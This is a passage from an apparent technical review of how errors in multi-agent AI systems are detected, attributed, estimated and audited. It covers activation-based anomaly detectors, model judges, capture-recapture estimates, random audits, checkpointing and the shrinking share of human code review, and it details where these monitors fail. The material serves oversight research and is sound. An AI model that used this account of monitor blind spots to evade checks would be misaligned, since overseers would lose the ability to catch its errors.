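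Chen and colleagues largely avoided the conflict by using public test tasks and a browser without personal data. They also removed file paths and possible personal details from the traces, and they suggest replacing sensitive text with hashes. A hash can show that two agents received the same text, but not that the text contained the wrong revenue figure. A company with real customers could store the full text separately, restrict access to it and delete it after a fixed period. Errors found after the deletion would be much harder to trace.

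### When several steps are to blame

Most benchmarks accept one step as the right answer, but experts often disagree about which step that is. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 runs. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the marked steps, while 27.8% had marks from two experts and 56.1% from just one. Some disagreements came from different views of the right approach. For example, one expert expected the agents to search the web first, while another thought it acceptable to start by writing code.

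A benchmark that accepts only one cause per failure can give a good method a low score. If each failure has three equally defensible causes, a method that always picks one of the three at random would score only 33%.

In and colleagues therefore had models rank the suspicious steps and compared the rankings with the experts'. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the steps that most experts marked are near the top. On runs of hand-built systems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and a random ranking scored 0.13. On runs of automatically built systems, the scores were 0.79 and 0.31. They conclude that the poor results in earlier studies came from the benchmarks rather than the models.

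That conclusion is probably too strong. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked and did not discuss their answers, so some of the disagreement may come from careless or mistaken labels. When Chen and colleagues asked annotators for a single decisive step, the annotators' agreement before discussion was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Ambiguity explains part of the models' low accuracy, but models also miss steps on which experts agree.

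When it is uncertain which step caused a failure, a ranked list of candidate steps is more suitable than a single answer. On the algorithm-generated part of Who&When, StepFinder's top three suggestions included the labelled step in about 60% of runs, twice as often as its top suggestion matched it.

#### Labels that are too easy to guess

A benchmark can make a bad method of locating failures look good. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) examines simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. Most failures occurred because the agent gave up, so no single action had made success impossible. The researchers labelled these failures at the point where the agent gave up, usually near the end of the run. A rule that always named the last step, without reading the run, was right 67–96% of the time.

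Replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). On those, always blaming the last step did about as well as chance. Naagarajan and Streif recommend subtracting the score of the best such rule, which picks a step without reading the run, from a method's accuracy. If a method scores 80% and the rule scores 75%, reading the run added only 5 percentage points.

Labels are more reliable when errors are inserted deliberately. *Who&When Pro* is a benchmark of 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run up to a certain step and then inserting one mistake. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark includes only mistakes that turned success into failure. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that in one of the benchmark's systems, the recorded reasoning stops where the mistake was inserted, so a model might find the step without understanding the mistake.

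### Searching for failures that nobody has noticed

Attribution starts only after someone knows a run has failed. If the retailer's staff accept the order for 1,330 units, nobody will open the trace. In most of these benchmarks, every run is a known failure, so their accuracy figures do not measure how many silent errors a company would find. *CatchBench* (2026) is an exception because it also tests whether a method can tell that a run failed.

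Naagarajan and Streif tested an activation-based detector that, unlike a probe, needs no examples of failure. It works as follows:

1. It collects the model's activations just before each action in runs that are known to have succeeded.
2. It calculates the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of each of the *d* numbers in the activation lists.
3. For each step of a new run, it measures how far the activations *h* are from normal: z = ‖(h − μ) / σ‖ / √d.
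4. It gives the run the highest *z* of any step and raises an alarm if this exceeds the score of 90% of the successful runs.

For example, if the means are (2, 5) and the standard deviations are (1, 2), the activations (4, 9) are each two standard deviations above their mean, so *z* is √(2² + 2²) / √2 = 2.

The table shows how well several methods distinguished failed runs from successful ones.

| Method | AUROC |
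|---|---|
| Distance of activations from normal | 0.79 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Search for repeated actions | 0.67 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| Distance of the text from normal | 0.55 |
| Model judge (Mistral, 24 billion parameters) | 0.43 |

The judge called 99% of runs failures, and its confidence in that verdict predicted failure no better than chance. Run length helped identify failures for the airline, where failing agents kept trying for longer, but not for the shop, where failed runs were slightly shorter. The text method depended heavily on which model played the customer. In another set of runs, changing that model lowered the text method's score from 0.81 to 0.55, while the activation method's score stayed at about 0.8.

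Even the activation method had trouble with the least visible failures, and its score fell to 0.62 when the researchers excluded every run with a tool error. They also warn that most alarms will be false if failures are rare, and suggest using the scores to decide which runs people should review first.

The detector needs successful runs to learn from. If every run had used the outdated sales table and the staff had accepted every order, those runs would count as successes and the detector would treat the error as normal.

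Provenance lets a program search all the traces more directly for orders that rely on an old version of the table, or on a figure that does not match its stated source. In the sample trace, the program could compare the year in the task with the year of each figure and flag the $345,000 before the buyer places the order. The search does not have to start from a known failure, but it finds only the kinds of error its developers anticipated.

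## Estimating what was missed and what checking costs

Searching traces for known kinds of error leaves an unknown number of others undetected. To decide whether to check more, a company has to estimate how many errors its current checks miss and compare the damage those errors do with the cost of finding them.

### Planting known errors

One way to measure a check is to plant errors and count how many it finds. Suppose the retailer plants 50 wrong growth rates among its agents' messages, and a model judge flags 40 of them, a recall of 80%. If the judge also finds 20 real errors, there were probably about 20 / 0.8 = 25, so it missed about five.

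Planted errors are often easier to find than real ones, but this estimate assumes they are equally hard. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested 12 models as reviewers of digital circuit designs. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs, which LLMs had introduced while writing code, but only 9 of 504 bugs that the researchers planted by changing a single operation in the same designs. Using the planted bugs to estimate the miss rate would have understated it by a factor of about three. One possible reason is that a swapped operator stands out, while code containing an LLM's own mistake looks right.

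Real errors can also be messier than planted ones. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test set for citation checkers, 79% of the real-world faulty citations had more than one wrong field, compared with 13% of the artificially altered ones. A citation with several wrong fields may be easier to catch, so planted errors can bias the estimate in either direction. Developers can plant copies of mistakes their agents have really made, but only those that somebody has already found.

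### Comparing what two detectors find

Two imperfect detectors can give an estimate without any planted errors. Suppose one confirms 40 errors and the other 30, with 12 in common. The second detector found 12 of the first one's 40, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all errors, its own 30 errors imply a total of about

N = n₁n₂ / m = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of errors each detector found, and *m* is the number both found. Together the detectors found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different errors, so they missed about 42.

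Ecologists use the same method to count animals, and software engineers have long used it to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives a variant, the Chapman estimate, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1, which comes to 97 for these counts.

Someone has to confirm the errors before using the formula, because false alarms make the estimate too high. They add to one detector's count without adding to the overlap. If the second detector's list also contained ten false alarms, the formula would give 40 × 40 / 12 = 133.

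The estimate is too low when the detectors share blind spots. Suppose there are another 50 errors that neither detector can find, perhaps because both rely on the same outdated sales table. The counts would still be 40, 30 and 12, and the formula would still give 100, but the true total would be 150. The estimate also falls if both detectors tend to find the same easy errors, because this increases the overlap.

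The overlap formula can greatly underestimate how many errors reviewers missed. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used code, tutorials and presentation scripts that contained 150 planted errors. A fresh session of the model that wrote them, Claude Opus 4.6, found 56, and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Together they found 85 different errors and missed 65. The formula estimates a total of 102 errors, which would mean they missed only 17. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, so the counts are approximate.

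Developers can use cases with known answers to test whether two detectors are independent. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) did this for programs that detect AI-written text. Both detectors in one pair wrongly flagged the same 5,278 human-written pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. But two detectors from the same developer tended to miss the same AI-written texts, with a correlation of 0.43 on one test set. Independent false alarms therefore don't guarantee independent misses, and the estimate of undetected errors depends on the misses.

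### Auditing a random sample

A random audit avoids this problem by comparing results with their sources, including results that no check has flagged. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) had four open models search 15,600 American companies' annual reports for numerical limits in loan conditions, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Two stronger models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, then read a sample of the reports in full.

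The sample included 220 reports in which all four models had found no limit. The readers found a limit in 16 of them. After weighting the sample and adding 50 misses found separately, Gun estimated that 5.2% of the unanimous negative answers were wrong, with a 95% interval of 2.5% to 9.2%. All four models had missed the limit in about one in eight of the reports that stated one.

Gun also fitted a standard statistical model that infers accuracy from the pattern of agreement alone. Under this model, each unanimous negative had less than a 0.01% chance of being wrong.

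All 16 sampled misses came from rules that the four models shared, such as the rule for which passages they received. In one case, all four correctly extracted a minimum interest coverage ratio of 2:1. The source sentence ran across a page break, so the software couldn't match their quotations to the text and deleted all four answers.

An audit also needs a clear definition of an error. If only standard loan tests count, Gun's estimate falls from 5% to about 1%. The readers were models and could have shared mistakes too. Gun labelled 30 clear-cut clauses without seeing the readers' answers, agreed with the readers on 24, disagreed on two and left four undecided.

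### How many results to audit

If a fault affects a share *p* of results, the chance that *n* random audits include at least one affected result is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the company needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

The misrouting bug Anthropic described gives two realistic values of *p*. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and at most 0.18% on Amazon's service.

| Share of results affected | Audits needed if every affected result reveals the fault | Audits needed if half do |
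|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 373 | 748 |
| 0.18% | 1,663 | 3,328 |

The last column is probably more realistic, because an answer from a faulty server can look normal or even be correct.

The audits must also be independent of each other. Anthropic's system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server. Suppose 0.8% of conversations go entirely to faulty servers, and an auditor checks ten requests from each of 37 conversations. The chance that these 370 audits find the fault is only 1 − 0.992³⁷, or 26%. Checking one request from each of 370 conversations would raise the chance to about 95%.

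Audits that find no errors set an upper limit on the error rate. After 373 such audits, the company can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.8% of results contain errors its auditors would recognise.

### Why most alarms can be false

Automatic checks can cover every result, but rare errors make their alarms hard to use. Suppose one result in 1,000 is wrong, and a check has 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. Among 100,000 results:

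- 100 are wrong, and the check flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are correct, and the check flags 999 of them.

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, point to real errors. Raising recall to 100% would hardly change this share, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to nearly half.

A second check on the flagged results can do even better. If it has the same recall and false-alarm rate as the first, and its mistakes are independent, it would leave about 90 real alarms and ten false ones. It would examine only 1,094 results, so it could be slower and more expensive per result than the first. If both checks misjudge the same correct results, though, most false alarms will remain.

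High false-alarm rates are common. The reviewers in *RTLReviewBench* rejected about 22% of correct designs. If one design in 1,000 were faulty, only about one in 230 of their alarms would be real.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays for itself if its cost is below the loss it prevents, after subtracting the cost of false alarms:

c < q r L − (1 − q) f a.

Here *c* is the cost of one check, *q* the error rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate. *L* is the loss from a missed error minus the cost of repairing it when caught, and *a* is the cost of handling a false alarm.

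If a wrong order costs the retailer $2,000 more than a corrected one, and a false alarm takes $20 of staff time, then at the error rate, recall and false-alarm rate from the last example, the check prevents an average loss of 0.001 × 0.95 × $2,000 = $1.90 per order. False alarms cost about $0.20 per order, so the check is worth running if it costs less than about $1.70 per order. If a wrong order cost only $200 more, the check would prevent an average loss of $0.19, which is less than the cost of the false alarms, so it would not be worth running even if it were free.

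*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives a similar threshold for a person who searches a draft for a mistake. If finding an existing mistake takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it loses 600, checking is worthwhile only when more than 5 / (600 − 10) = 0.85% of drafts contain a mistake. In this model, while the AI's error rate is above that threshold, the person should spend less time checking as the AI improves, so the share of finished drafts that still contain a mistake stays at 0.85%. A better AI therefore speeds up the work but doesn't make finished drafts more accurate until its own error rate falls below the threshold. Showing that the rate is below the threshold takes about 352 audits in which no mistakes are found.

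The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of the error rate. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review financial briefs, 30% of which contained a planted wrong figure. When given the true rate, the model let no wrong figures through. When told the rate was 3%, it skipped checking in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. Given the costs in its instructions, skipping was reasonable at a 3% error rate. A warning to treat that rate as unverified hardly helped.

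### How often to check a long run

An agent on a long task can save its state at intervals and return to the last correct state if a check finds an error. More frequent checks take more effort but reduce the work that must be repeated after an error. Years ago, engineers of scientific supercomputers solved the problem of choosing how often to check.

Suppose an agent works for *W* steps, then checks the result and saves its state. Checking and saving together take as much work as *V* steps. Silent errors occur at a rate of λ per step.

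1. Checking and saving adds V/W to the cost of each step.
2. A block of *W* steps contains an error with a probability of about λW.
3. The agent then repeats all *W* steps, which adds λW² per block on average, or λW per step.

The overhead is therefore about

V/W + λW.

The first part falls as *W* grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −V/W² + λ, to zero gives

W = √(V/λ),

where the overhead is 2√(λV). For *V* = 10 and λ = 0.001, the agent should check every 100 steps, and the overhead is 10% + 10% = 20%. Checking every 50 or every 200 steps raises it to only 25%, so a rough estimate of the error rate is good enough.

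*Coping with silent errors in HPC applications* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2017) derives the same result with separate terms for the time taken to check and the time taken to save state. It also shows that adding quick checks between saves can help. If a check takes one step and a save takes nine, three evenly spaced checks per save reduce the overhead from 20% to about 18%, because the agent finds many errors earlier and repeats less work.

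Saving a system's state sometimes takes much less time than checking it, for example when a person does the checking. The earlier paper *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) describes a case in which each save took six seconds, each check took 100 seconds, and three saves per check worked best. When a check detects an error, the system tests the saved states from newest to oldest until it finds a correct one.

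These formulas rest on assumptions that agents often break:

- **Errors are random and independent.** Rerunning a block should normally give the right result, but it won't if the model makes the same mistake every time.
- **Checks are perfect.** An agent can otherwise save a corrupted state and treat it as sound.
- **Actions are reversible.** Restoring the agent's files doesn't cancel an order that the supplier has already shipped.

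*Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors* (Benoit, Herault and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the second assumption. It considers errors that grow until they are detectable, at most *D* steps after they occur. The system checks and saves every *D* − 1 steps and keeps two saved states. A clean check confirms the newer one, since any error before it would be detectable by now. After an alarm, the system goes back to the older one. However, an agent's mistake may never become easier to detect. Once the 25% growth rate from the old table is in a purchase plan, it looks no more suspicious a hundred steps later.

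### What the checks cost

The table compares the main kinds of check. The costs come from different models and tasks, so they show orders of magnitude.

| Check | What it can catch | Extra cost | When the answer arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksums on matrix products | Large arithmetic errors | Inference 6–13% slower | During inference |
| Probe on activations | Some content errors, such as invented names | Almost none | While the model writes |
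| Recalculation by a program | Any wrong value the program can recompute | Usually negligible | Before the action |
| Vote with a lead of three | Random mistakes | About three runs per step instead of one | Before the action |
| Model judge | Some wrong steps of any kind | About 0.5–9 cents per code change | Before the action |
| Replay on a trusted copy | Mainly persistent execution errors | One pass over the text, 3–5 times as fast as generating it | After the answer |
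| Cryptographic proof | Any execution error in the proved computation | 41–50 times the inference in one system | A minute or more after the answer |
| Human review | Errors of any kind, given the sources | About a quarter of the time the task takes by hand | Minutes to days later |
| Random audit | Recurring errors, including those all other checks miss | Hundreds or thousands of reviews | Often after the damage |

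The timing of a check matters as much as its price. A replay run next week is too late to stop today's wrong order, but it can reveal a faulty server before next month's orders. Finding the fault is a separate expense. Ekka's diagnoses, for example, cost $30 each.

The figures for the model judge come from *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), which had three Claude models review software patches, some of them plausible but wrong. A set of 270 reviews cost $23.30 with Opus, $8.77 with Sonnet and $1.23 with Haiku.

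More thorough checks cost more because they involve running something. For the system in *FactReview* (2026), which verifies claims in research papers, model calls cost $3.20 per paper, but the total averaged $14.40 for papers whose experiments the system also ran. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), a set-up with one model critic and one round of review solved 62.7% of tasks at $0.47 each, including the agent's own work. The cost differences between review set-ups came mainly from the agent's work rather than from the critics.

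A model judge can also be slower than a more accurate check. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a program tested research claims against recorded evidence and caught all 553 planted faults. Model judges with the same evidence caught about 60% and took nine to ten times as long. The program can test only claims that somebody has put into a checkable form, which takes extra work.

Having a stronger model review a weaker model's work can cost more than having the stronger model do the work itself. In another of Lijo's tests, the small Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted briefs and Sonnet 5.5 reviewed them. This cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write them alone, and neither arrangement produced a wrong figure.

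### How much work people still review

Human review is by far the most expensive check to apply to everything. Lijo cites figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, where experts took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review someone else's attempt. At that pace, the 373 audits for a fault that affects 0.8% of results would take 678 hours. Reviewing 373 patches with Opus would cost about $32 at the prices above. These are very different kinds of work, but the gap helps explain why companies are handing review to models.

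*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked a software company that had told its 802 developers to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
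| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse. But developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, so this measure misses errors that stay hidden.

Open-source AI projects show a similar pattern. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people other than the author reviewed about 80% of code changes that showed no sign of AI use. For changes by developers who operate fleets of agents, the share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

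Automated review also creates work for people. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers. In the survey, 82% had used AI for review, and 89% said they checked whether AI comments on code they were reviewing were valid.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review is no longer worth the time. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on it, and the paper predicts that the number of defects only people catch will keep shrinking. The stable reversal rate reported by He et al. gives this argument some support. But the value of human review depends on what AI reviewers miss, and a company can't learn that from their reports, so people still need to audit a random sample of changes even if they stop reviewing every one.

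### Where checks pay most

Under the rule for a single check, a check is most useful where a missed error would do the most damage, above all just before an irreversible action. Regularly spaced checks can miss these points. Suppose an agent checks its work every 100 steps and sends an order at step 130. At an error rate of 0.001 per step, there is about a 3% chance of an error in the 30 steps since the last check, and the next check, at step 200, is too late to stop the order. Moving that check to just before the order would cover those 30 steps.

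Handoffs that feed many agents are the other obvious place to check. Checking the analyst's growth rate takes the same work whether one agent or ten will use it, but the possible loss grows with every agent that relies on it. In Yu and colleagues' tests, an error in the agents' shared input did far more damage than one that reached a single agent. An early check can also catch a wrong figure before other agents turn it into prose.

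The retailer could have a program recompute the growth rate before the analyst sends it and compare the sales table with payment records. Just before the order goes out, a second program could check that the quantity follows from the confirmed growth rate and pass unusually large orders to a person. The retailer could also hold each order for an hour before sending it, so that slower checks have time to finish while the order can still be cancelled.
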